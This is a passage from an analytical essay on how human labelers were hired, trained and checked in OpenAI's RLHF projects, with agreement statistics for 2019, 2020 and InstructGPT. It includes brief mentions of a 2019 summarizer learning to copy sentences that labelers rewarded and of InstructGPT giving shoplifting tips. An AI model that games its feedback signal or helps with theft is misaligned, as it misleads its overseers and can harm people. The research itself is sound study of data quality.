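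A small extension of the model gives a rough estimate of the shared bias. Suppose that on some fraction of items the labelers shared a different idea of the right answer from the researchers, and that both groups otherwise made random errors as before. That fraction would have to be about 40% (±14 points) to lower the prediction for TL;DR to 38%. For sentiment, it is about 10% (±18 points), so the sentiment labels show no clear sign of a shared bias but don't rule out a moderate one.

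The labelers agreed with one another more often on TL;DR than on sentiment (46% against 38%), but that does not mean the TL;DR labels were better. Training went well on sentiment with only 5,000 comparisons and badly on TL;DR with 60,000. The tasks differ in other ways, but Reidsma and Carletta's simulation would suggest that the errors in the sentiment labels were random enough for a reward model to average out, while those in the TL;DR labels followed a pattern that it could learn.

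### How far the assumptions matter

The model is crude, though some of its simplifications are harmless. For example, labelers differ in accuracy, but if they are paired at random, their expected agreement depends only on the group's average accuracy.

Differences in difficulty between items matter more. Under the one-coin model, the predicted researcher–labeler agreement above chance is the geometric mean of the two groups' own agreement above chance. For TL;DR, this is $\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.36} \approx 0.27$, and adding the 0.25 expected by chance gives the 52%. This prediction stays the same if hard items are equally hard for both groups, but falls if the groups find different items hard. In the most extreme case, everyone either knows the answer or guesses, and whether the researchers know it is independent of whether the labelers do. The prediction for TL;DR is then 35%, which would fit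 the data without any shared bias. But items that were clear to the researchers would probably have been clearer to the labelers too, unless the two groups were looking for different things.

People also choose some wrong options more often than others. *Spectral Methods meet EM* compared several ways of recovering correct labels from workers' answers. On a bird-identification dataset, two methods built on the one-coin model got 27.8% of the labels wrong, while a method that allowed each worker a different pattern of mistakes got 10.1% wrong. If labelers and researchers both tend to choose the same wrong summary, all three agreement rates rise. If mainly the labelers choose it, they share a bias, which the test should detect.

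Carelessness can produce a shared bias. If hurried labelers all click on the first summary they see, they will agree with one another without having any opinion about the summaries. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in two datasets of people's ratings, where inconsistent answers tended to lean in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

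The three rates therefore can't distinguish a considered standard from a shortcut that many labelers use, because both make labelers agree with one another more than with the researchers. Checking whether each labeler is consistent wouldn't help either. As Ghafouri and colleagues explain, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. They suggest asking people how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups respond differently to the same items.

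A preference for copying could explain a good part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because all 100 items contained summaries from the starting model, which copied only about 4% of its sentences. If each summary had three sentences, about 39% of the four-summary items would contain at least one copied sentence, and on some of those the researchers and labelers would have chosen the same summary anyway. Ziegler and colleagues published no agreement rates for the trained policy's summaries, where copying was common and the labelers' standard mattered most.

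### A conflict between the paper's table and its text

The body of the 2019 paper reports researcher–labeler agreement of 38% on sentiment and 46% on TL;DR, but the table in its appendix gives those same figures for agreement between two labelers. Either the body or the table must be wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats the figures from the body, so readers may well see those first.

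The error margins support the table. Each item had judgments from five labelers but only two researchers, so rates that involve researchers should be less certain. In the table, both rates involving researchers have margins of 5 points, and the rate for two labelers has a margin of 2. If 38% and 46% were the researcher–labeler rates, a rate based on two researchers per item would have the smaller margin and a rate based on five labelers would have the larger one, which is the opposite of what we should expect.

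If the table's two rows were swapped by mistake, the test would give the opposite result. The model would predict researcher–labeler agreement of about 47% on TL;DR, against an observed 46%, and about 51% on sentiment, against an observed 38%. Random error would then be enough to explain the TL;DR labels, and the shared bias would be in the sentiment task. The sentiment policy turned out well, which is another reason to trust the table, but not an independent one, because the agreement rates are supposed to help explain how the policies turned out.

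### The 2020 rates

In the 2020 project, researchers and labelers agreed much more. Stiennon and colleagues took their main figures from pairs of summaries written by their smaller supervised model, because the researchers had labeled more of these pairs than any other kind. They also reported some rates for other two-way comparisons.

| Comparisons | Researcher and labeler | Two labelers | Two researchers |
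|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77 ± 2% | not reported | 73 ± 4% |
| Reward model training data | 73 ± 3% | 72% | not reported |
| Main evaluation on Reddit posts | 73 ± 3% | 73 ± 2% | not reported |

No row has all three rates, so the 2019 test can't be repeated exactly. But if researchers also agreed with each other about 73% of the time on the other comparisons, the one-coin model would predict researcher–labeler agreement of 72% to 73% in the last two rows, which is what the project found. There is no sign of the 2019 pattern, in which labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers.

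Labelers agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The difference is only 4 points, less than its standard error, so it may be due to chance, but it could also be real. In the two-option version of the model, two researchers who agree 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. Someone who was always right would agree with each of them 84% of the time, and a labeler who was right 90% of the time would agree with each about 77% of the time.

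Labelers could plausibly have been that careful, since they spent thousands of hours on the task and the researchers did it only occasionally. Or researchers may have erred in opposite directions. If one gave a bit too much weight to coverage and another to brevity, a labeler who fell between them would agree with each more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Either way, researchers' agreement with one another is not an upper limit on how well labelers can do.

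### Difficulty and discussion

Researcher–labeler agreement varied widely around these averages, from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled from the same trained policy, and the easiest were between a supervised model's summary and the reference summary. Agreement among researchers had a similar range, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. A project could therefore raise its agreement rate considerably just by measuring it on easier pairs.

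Discussion made an even larger difference. When researchers had discussed the comparisons with one another, they agreed about 95% of the time. This could mean that most of their disagreements were oversights, such as a missed detail in the post, that they corrected once someone pointed them out. It could also mean that they settled on a common way of weighing accuracy against coverage.

Hagendorff and Fabi urge caution about the 95% figure because psychological studies show that people in groups tend to conform, and the judgment they converge on is not necessarily better than their original ones. A better test would be to have the researchers discuss one set of comparisons and then label a new set separately. If they had developed a common standard, they should also agree more on the new set.

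### Comparing the two years

Comparing the 2019 and 2020 rates requires the chance correction described earlier, which as a formula is

$$S = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Here $a$ is the observed agreement rate and $c$ is the rate expected by chance. $S$ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Artstein and Poesio describe this coefficient, which assumes that someone choosing at random is equally likely to pick any option. The assumption often fails when people sort items into categories, because some categories are much more common than others. If 95% of sentences in a dialogue are statements, two people who label sentences at random in that proportion will agree about 90% of the time. The assumption is reasonable here because all the summaries in a comparison came from the same model, so a summary's place in the list did not affect its chance of being the best.

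| Chance-corrected agreement | 2019, TL;DR | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher and labeler | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | 0.28 | 0.44 (training data) |

Researcher–labeler agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.54, far more than sampling error could explain. The body of the 2019 paper gives the starting figure as 0.28, and the increase is still large if that figure is correct.

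The comparisons differed in difficulty, however. In 2019, people chose among four mostly inaccurate summaries from a model with no training in summarization. In 2020, they chose between two summaries from a model that had learned from human-written ones, and the 2020 rates leave out ties. With four options, the best two are also more likely to be nearly equal, which the correction does not account for.

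The researchers' agreement with one another hardly changed between the two years, at 0.48 and 0.46. They judged the same kinds of items as the labelers in each year, so if the 2020 comparisons had been easier, the researchers should have agreed more too. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the labelers, although the researchers' rates are uncertain by 0.07 or 0.08, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which of the changes made in 2020 was responsible.

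Later datasets often have lower agreement among labelers than the 2020 project did. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, two datasets of human preferences between model responses. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. These figures aren't strictly comparable with $S$. Without researcher labels for comparison, they also can't show whether the labelers were careless or had different standards.

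Asking the same person to label an item twice would provide some of the missing evidence. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes combining this measure with agreement between people. If labelers disagree with one another but repeat their own choices, they probably have different standards. If they also contradict themselves, the items are more likely to be ambiguous or difficult. If they agree with one another at a given time but change their answers later, the paper treats this as a possible sign of systematic errors. But labelers who always look for copied sentences would pass both checks, so repeat labels could supplement a comparison with the researchers' choices but not replace it.

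## How the 2020 project trained its labelers

Six of the nine researchers on the 2020 summarization project had also worked on the 2019 one. The team switched from online to batch collection and took over the training and supervision of labelers, which they had largely left to Scale AI in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues note that their procedures became more rigorous as the project went on, so they probably checked the earliest labels less than they would have under the full procedure.

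### Settling the standard before hiring

The researchers said explicitly that they wanted summaries that were as good as possible in their own judgment. They hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary.

The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves, then hired a small number of labelers to do comparisons too. They discussed the disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group. In 2019, the researchers had measured agreement only after collecting the data, so a difference over copying could last for the whole project. Discussing disagreements with a few labelers took little effort and helped find such differences early.

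The new instructions were much fuller. They explained Reddit and its slang, gave an example of a labeled comparison, and listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance:

1. Essence: it represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it serves the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.
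5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it is written in the same style as the post.

The 2019 instructions did not rank qualities by importance or mention brevity. Ziegler and colleagues later attributed much of the disagreement to the need to trade one quality against another. The 2020 list gave labelers a reason to reject an accurate copied passage that missed the point of the post.

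But the published excerpt from the 2020 instructions doesn't mention copying either. If anything, a copied sentence matches the style of the post perfectly. According to the instructions, there were also no hard rules for weighing the qualities, and labelers would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. So the written list can't be the whole reason the new labelers judged differently.

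One example shows how much the list left open. A Reddit user was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14, and about organizing her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said that she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example because it was hard, so it is not typical.

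For some evaluations, the researchers avoided the trade-off by asking labelers to rate coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality separately, from 1 to 7. Labelers had descriptions of scores 1, 4 and 7, and answers to questions from the first few labelers. Any statement, however small, that the post did not support limited the accuracy score to at most 5. This resembled the less ambiguous tasks that the 2019 team had recommended, but the researchers still trained the reward model on overall comparisons.

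### Paid practice and hourly pay

New labelers started with paid training, in which they all judged the same set of summaries. For some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

This addressed the weakness in Scale's 2019 filter, which could pass labelers who used a shortcut if its trusted labelers used it too. A labeler who always picked the copied summary would now disagree with the researchers on any practice pairs in which the copy was worse, though the paper doesn't describe the practice set in enough detail to show whether it included such pairs. The explanations may have mattered more than the cutoff, because they could teach the researchers' standard to labelers whom the cutoff could only remove.

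OpenAI paid the labelers by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they evaluated. The 2019 team had suspected that some labelers worked quickly by checking mainly for copying. Hourly pay removes the most direct reason to hurry, but the labelers still had to meet the minimum speed.

Hourly pay is unusual in this kind of work. According to *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, pay a flat rate per task by default. In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) warn that paying per task may lead people to sacrifice accuracy for speed, and that the payment method can affect even people working in good faith.

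Two experiments on Mechanical Turk give this worry some support. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. The way pay was calculated did affect quality, since people who had to complete a quota did better work for less money than people on an equivalent piece rate. A quota is not an hourly wage, though, and neither experiment involved comparing summaries.

Mercor's guide *Incentive structures* recommends paying annotators by the hour rather than by the task, at least at the start of a project. Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI developers, reports that many of the top labs it works with have adopted hourly pay. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, but the guide suggests that OpenAI's 2020 choice of hourly pay later became common. It is unclear how much hourly pay helped in 2020, partly because Scale's pay scheme in 2019 is unknown.

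### Reading the summary before the post

Before labelers saw a post, they read its summaries and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they exposed ambiguities that a labeler might miss after reading the post. The 2019 instructions had also asked for summaries that made sense on their own, but someone who has just read the post can fill in a summary's gaps without noticing.

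The notes also made it less convenient for labelers to judge a summary by looking for sentences copied from the post. Labelers can match sentences without understanding the summary or the post, but they have to read a summary properly to explain it. They could still look for copied sentences after writing their notes, and a clear copied sentence would be easy to explain.

Labelers then compared two summaries on a 9-point scale, with each end meaning they were confident that one particular summary was better. OpenAI built its own website where labelers could also explain a decision or raise a concern about a question. In 2019, Scale's system had returned only the number of the chosen summary, without the labeler's reasons. The written explanations later helped the 2020 team decide whether labelers' surprising preferences on news articles were mistakes.

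The researchers also used the confidence ratings when choosing between candidate reward models. For each labeler, they estimated a confidence threshold above which they could expect to agree with the labels 80% of the time on average. They tested the candidate models only on labels above that threshold.

### Checking the labels between batches

Batch collection gave the researchers time to examine labels before training on them, which the 30-minute turnaround of 2019 had not allowed.

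Most comparisons in the 2020 project went to only one labeler each, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared questions to measure how often labelers agreed, and showed labelers their disagreements to help them improve. On its own, this check could miss a shortcut that labelers shared, as Scale's benchmark could.

The researchers therefore labeled some comparisons themselves throughout the project and measured their agreement with each labeler. The 2019 team had published agreement rates only for the starting model's summaries. The 2020 checks included pairs of summaries written by trained policies, where a new bad habit was most likely to appear.

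Labelers could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes went through disagreements with individual labelers on video calls. Labelers could easily report strange output through these channels, which would have been useful in 2019, when a model trained overnight on a reward with the wrong sign. Discussion among labelers could create or correct a shared bias, but the researchers could use their own labels to detect one.

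The researchers kept good labelers for the life of the project and dismissed those who performed worst. But standards can shift as people gain experience or new labelers join, and the 2019 team had already seen its early 1-to-10 ratings drift. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and the reference summary in most batches. A change over time in labelers' preference between the two would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant. This is a good test for drift, but it would not reveal a bias that labelers had from the start.

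### What it cost and what it produced

About 80 contractors spent thousands of hours producing the training set of 64,832 comparisons, and the researchers spent a significant but unreported amount of their own time on it. If the contractors worked only 2,000 hours, each comparison took almost two minutes on average. The researchers did not publish wages, so the total cost is unknown, but they considered the data expensive compared with earlier work. Training the larger policy took 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

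Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the references. It was about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, or about 65% after the researchers controlled for length. On the 7-point scale, labelers gave the larger policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised model of the same size.

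These win rates are much lower than the 96% from 2019, but they are better evidence of good summaries because the researchers checked them. Researchers and labelers agreed on 73% (±3%) of the comparisons in these evaluations.

In a forum discussion of OpenAI's post, one commenter objected that the final evaluators appeared to be the same labelers who had supplied the training data. Such labelers would naturally favor a policy trained on their own preferences over a model trained on Reddit users' summaries. The 2019 evaluation had the same weakness.

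The agreement rate is a partial answer. In principle, 73% agreement allows for a large difference. If the labeler had chosen the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and the researcher had chosen the reference in every disagreement, the researchers would have preferred the policy only 43% of the time. But labelers disagreed with one another as often as with the researchers, which suggests that most of the disagreement was random error and so would not all have favored the policy.

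The policies also copied much less than the 2019 policies did. Stiennon and colleagues found the longest sequence of word pairs that appeared in the same order in both the post and the summary, and measured copying as that sequence's share of the summary's word pairs.

| Model, evaluated on Reddit posts | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training in summarization | 66.7% | 61.4% |
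| Supervised | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 53.3% | 46.0% |

In the 2020 project, human feedback slightly increased copying in the smaller model and slightly reduced it in the larger one. In 2019, it had turned a model that rarely copied whole sentences into one that did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts. The two projects measured copying differently, but the 2020 labels clearly did not push the policy toward copying as the 2019 labels had.

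### How much the labelers explain

The better results did not come from labeler training alone, because much else changed between the projects:

| | 2019, main runs | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting model | GPT-2, with no training in summarization | Supervised model trained on reference summaries |
| Summaries in each comparison | Four | Two |
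| Training comparisons that included a reference summary | None | About 44% |
| Length of summaries | 55 to 75 tokens when shown to labelers | Under 48 tokens |
| Reddit posts | Little filtering | Filtered by topic, length and quality |
| Networks for the policy and for predicting its reward | Shared | Separate |

No experiment isolates the effect of the labelers. OpenAI attributes part of the success to larger models. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On learning to summarize* guesses that better labels and a larger model were the main causes. Size is a weak explanation for the success of the smaller 2020 policy, which had less than twice as many parameters as the 2019 policy. However, the two policies also differed in their training before any human feedback.

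The strongest alternative explanation for the drop in copying is that the 2020 policies started from supervised training. One version of the 2019 policy did too, and after training on feedback from the 2019 labelers, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts. A policy that starts out paraphrasing produces few copies for labelers to reward, and the penalty for drifting keeps it close to where it started. The 2020 policies might therefore have avoided wholesale copying even with the 2019 labelers.

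In 2019, human feedback barely improved the accuracy of the version that avoided copying, and labelers strongly preferred the policy that copied. In 2020, human feedback improved the supervised models on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Starting from a supervised model can explain why the policy stopped copying, but the much larger improvement from feedback must be due to some combination of better labels and larger models.

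The most informative comparison is between lead-3, the first three sentences of a Reddit post, and the reference summary. No model wrote either one, so the policy's size and starting point can't affect the result. In 2019, labelers preferred lead-3 to the reference by 97% to 3%. In 2020, the reward models scored lead-3 above the reference only 37% of the time (for the smaller model) or 44% (for the larger one).

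The 2020 figures come from reward models rather than people, and those models had never trained on lead-3 summaries. But the 2020 labelers also rated simple extractive summaries of Reddit posts poorly.

Filtering the references probably explains only a little of the reversal. According to the 2020 reward model, the summaries that the researchers filtered out were about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred than those they kept. The 97% came from majority votes of three labelers, so an individual labeler might have chosen lead-3 about 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. A drop from 90% to 44% cuts the odds by a factor of more than 10, so the labelers' standard for Reddit summaries probably did change.

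The paper does not show which part of the procedure changed labelers' agreement with researchers. The 2020 project hired different people and also trained them. Of the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. The paper gives no agreement rates from before and after onboarding, which would have helped separate the effect of training from the effect of selection.

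A direct test would be to give the same summaries to two randomly chosen groups of new labelers, one with the 2019 instructions and one with the 2020 training, and then train a copy of the same model on each group's labels. Varying the pay, the feedback and the naive interpretations separately would show which of them was worth the money. Stiennon and colleagues did not run such tests, as they were trying to produce a good summarizer rather than study labelers.

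### The same labelers on whole books

OpenAI trained labelers in a similar way the following year for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). The project trained models to summarize novels by summarizing short passages, then summarizing those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. OpenAI hired many of the same labelers and again paid them by the hour. Labelers often received detailed feedback on their work from a second labeler and could respond to it. The researchers and labelers talked frequently on Slack.

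The guidelines filled two gaps that had caused trouble in the earlier projects. Labelers were to reward abstraction, meaning that a summary should describe larger themes where possible instead of listing events. They also had to judge how well each summary used the length it was allowed, for example when one had 100 tokens and the other 200. Wu and colleagues found that length had an insignificant effect on quality ratings under these guidelines, whereas in 2020 the policies had learned to write summaries close to the length limit because labelers preferred them.

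For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 recent books, which took more than 12 hours per book on average. They agreed on the relative quality of model-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. This is higher than the 2020 rates, but the models varied widely in quality, so many pairs may have been easy to judge. Agreement fell when the text to be summarized was less coherent.

The book project also provided a comparison that the 2020 project lacked the resources to make. The 2020 supervised models learned from summaries by Reddit users, while the policies learned from the judgments of trained labelers. Comparing their results therefore could not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of who supplied the data. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would have had labelers spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for a model to imitate.

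Wu and colleagues ran this test on short passages from books, with the same trained labelers writing summaries and comparing them. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained to imitate 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data of each kind, the model that used comparisons was significantly better. Labelers also made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote summaries, at 1.8 minutes per comparison, because they usually made three for every passage they read.

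Comparisons therefore had an advantage even when the same people produced both kinds of data, but only with enough data. The 2020 project had far more comparisons than this, so its gains over supervised learning probably did not come only from replacing Reddit users with trained labelers. Summarizing Reddit posts is a different task, however, so the advantage may not be the same size there.

### Screening and training on Mechanical Turk

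Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that ordinary quality controls often achieve little. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that annotators in an image-labeling task became less accurate as items demanded more effort, and that only one of several standard methods for improving quality worked.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried to find Mechanical Turk workers who could evaluate summaries well. They started with 200 experienced workers who had approval rates of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, put the instructions into their own words, and rated three summaries, the last of which contained a hidden attention check. To pass, workers had to match the researchers' ratings with at most one mistake.

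Only 26 passed, and 62 failed the attention check. The 26 could then rate 40 more summaries to show that they could handle a long task, and 12 finished. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who qualified.

These workers agreed with each other much more than workers who had not gone through the screening. In a new task, they judged how much information a summary shared with a reference summary. Eight of the 12 completed it, and their agreement was 0.534 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The unscreened workers' agreement was 0.080, and combining their ratings in groups of five raised it only to 0.188.

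Rushing explained some of the poor work but not most of it. One worker who had passed the first test submitted many of the later ratings in less time than it takes to read the article, and removing that person raised the group's agreement from 0.396 to 0.454. But among the unscreened workers, keeping only those who spent long enough to read the text and completed at least three sets of ratings barely changed agreement.

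Zhang and colleagues could not show that the screened workers' ratings were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their ratings and those of experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to rule out either a strong relationship or none. The workers had matched the researchers on the entry test, but this did not guarantee that they would match experts on a different task.

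Zhang and colleagues' workers learned from written examples, took a test and then worked alone, without the continuing feedback that the 2020 project gave its labelers. The researchers concluded that the workers needed further training in correctness, and suggested that the longer task include a check against correct answers.

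## How InstructGPT screened its labelers

The 2020 labelers judged summaries, but InstructGPT's labelers had to judge answers to almost anything OpenAI's users typed, from requests for book ideas to questions about code. Some requests were offensive or dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues report that about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content and about 8% were ambiguous.

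The 2020 onboarding had taught and tested only the comparison of summaries, and someone good at that can still miss an insult aimed at a group they know little about. For InstructGPT, the researchers wanted labelers who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs, so they tested candidates before choosing whom to hire.

### The four criteria

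The researchers judged candidates on four things:

1. Flagging sensitive text: candidates marked which prompts and outputs could arouse strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. The researchers had labeled the same items and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
2. Ranking outputs: candidates ranked several outputs for the same user prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
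3. Writing: candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.
4. Self-assessment: candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used the self-assessment to assemble a team that could together recognize sensitive speech about many groups. The self-assessment had no cutoff, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results.

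It's hard to tell how demanding the screening was. A 75% cutoff on rankings looks high, because researchers in 2020 agreed with one another only 73% of the time on summaries, but the test may have used easier comparisons. A 75% cutoff on flagging could be very low. If only a fifth of the items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 80%. Ouyang and colleagues do not report the share of sensitive items, the length of the test, or how many candidates took it and failed.

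Three of the four criteria concerned sensitive content, which was a small part of the work. The labelers' skill at handling such content had a limited effect on the model, because the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. The researchers cite this priority to explain why InstructGPT gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so skill at recognizing harmful text mattered more.

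### Why the team was small

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers, half as many as in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people who do the work full-time.

Once hired, the labelers went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The researchers gave feedback and rewrote confusing or inconsistent instructions. They also replaced a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The new questions were more specific, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class.

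The labeling website made it harder to rank outputs at a glance. Labelers rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it before ranking the whole set. The researchers encouraged them to mark outputs of similar quality as tied.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. All agreed that the instructions were clear, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. They also appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. These are good signs, but unhappy labelers may have been less likely to respond. Labelers can also misread instructions that they find clear.

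In a small team, each person's habits also affect more of the data. If 40 people had shared the 33,207 training prompts equally, each would have ranked outputs for about 830 of them. To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to only one labeler each, so there was usually no second label to reveal a mistake.

### What the held-out labelers showed

In 2019 and 2020, the people who evaluated the policy came from the same pool of labelers that had supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this by hiring held-out labelers, who produced no training data. They came from the same vendors as the training labelers but did not take the screening test.

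The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the training labelers did. This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the preferences of 40 people.

But GPT-3 was easy to beat. In one example, which the researchers picked to show the difference, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Labelers don't need to pass a screening test to choose between those, so the result is little evidence of whether the two groups would agree on outputs closer in quality.

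Training labelers, who had passed the screening test, agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Held-out labelers, who had not taken it, agreed more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%, and the gap is too large to be sampling error.

One possible reason is that the two groups judged different items. The held-out labelers' rate can't come from training data, since they produced none. If it comes from the evaluations, it includes many comparisons between models of very different quality. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, and those outputs are harder to tell apart. In 2020, the difficulty of the comparisons had made a large difference to agreement. Ouyang and colleagues do not say which items they used for either rate.

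The screening could also have lowered agreement. The researchers looked for people familiar with different groups, and these people may notice different problems in the same output.

More importantly, the test selected people who agreed with the researchers, not people who agreed with one another. The random-error model from earlier shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that two researchers would agree 73% of the time, as in 2020. If everyone had the same standard and made only random errors, the model predicts that researchers would agree with the screened labelers 73% of the time and with the unscreened ones 75%. Now suppose that the unscreened labelers shared a different standard on some fraction $d$ of the items. Their agreement with one another would stay at 77%, but their agreement with the researchers would become

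$$0.75 - 0.50\,d$$

The unscreened labelers' advantage disappears once $d$ reaches about 5%. At 15%, they would agree with the researchers only 68% of the time.

The published rates therefore can't show whether screening worked. Testing this would require the researcher–labeler agreement rate for both groups on the same comparisons, and the paper and its appendices don't give this rate for the production data, even for the screened labelers. The researchers had access to the same labeling website, so they could have measured the rate by labeling a few hundred comparisons themselves.

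*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement among annotators and agreement with the designers' labels as two ways of validating data. InstructGPT's researchers used agreement with their own labels to choose labelers, but published only the labelers' agreement with one another. The closest substitute for a figure on researcher–labeler agreement after hiring is the 75% cutoff on the hiring test, which probably overstates later agreement for labelers who only just passed, because some of them will have been lucky.

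### Predicting labelers the reward model had not seen

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models depended on particular labelers. They divided the training labelers into five groups with about the same amount of data, trained a reward model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. They did this for each group in turn, with three random seeds.

The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the unseen group with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the groups they had trained on. (The appendix swaps the two figures, evidently by mistake.) Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost only about an eighth of their advantage over chance when the labelers were new, which means that most of what they had learned was common to the groups.

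The labelers in all five groups had passed the screening test, so this experiment does not show how well the reward models would predict the preferences of unscreened labelers. It also can't detect a bias shared by all five groups, because a reward model trained on four of them would learn the bias and correctly predict the fifth group's biased preferences.

### Longer tests after InstructGPT

Meta used a longer series of tests for the models described in *Llama 2* (2023). Candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. They then answered 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In a third test, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. Finally, they wrote answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, and the team graded those answers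 by hand.

Meta's 31-question test required at least 87% agreement. People who agree with one another about as often as the 2020 researchers did would rarely score that high on ordinary comparisons, so Meta probably chose questions with fairly clear answers. If so, passing would show that a candidate understood the guidelines, but not how they would decide close cases.

A test this short also gives some wrong results. If questions are independent, someone who would agree with the team 80% of the time in the long run has a 23% chance of passing, and someone who would agree 90% of the time has a 19% chance of failing.

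Meta expanded its team of labelers as it collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, questions whether Meta gave its tests to the people who made these comparisons or only to those who wrote example answers. Meta describes the tests as being for its "different data collection tasks", and two of them included ranking, so they may have covered both groups. The survey found nothing in Meta's later publications about how the company selected labelers.

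Some newer projects have published their procedures in detail. For *MENLO* (2025), which evaluates how much models sound like native speakers in 47 languages, the researchers ran live training sessions and wrote the answer key themselves. Expert labelers who scored too low had to retrain. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dilemmas between values, required a master's degree, a theory exam and a practical test.

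| Project | Labels used as the standard | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Researchers' | About 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings; about 6 of 7 for writing |
| *Llama 2* | Meta's team's | 80% agreement on 42 questions; at least 27 of 31 on another test |
| *MENLO* | Researchers' | 80% accuracy |
| *D2VBench* | Experts' | 85 of 100 on theory; kappa above 0.75 on 50 samples |

D2VBench's practical threshold, a kappa of 0.75, is stricter than InstructGPT's 75% agreement because kappa corrects for chance agreement. With two equally common options, a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to 87.5% raw agreement, while 75% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.5.

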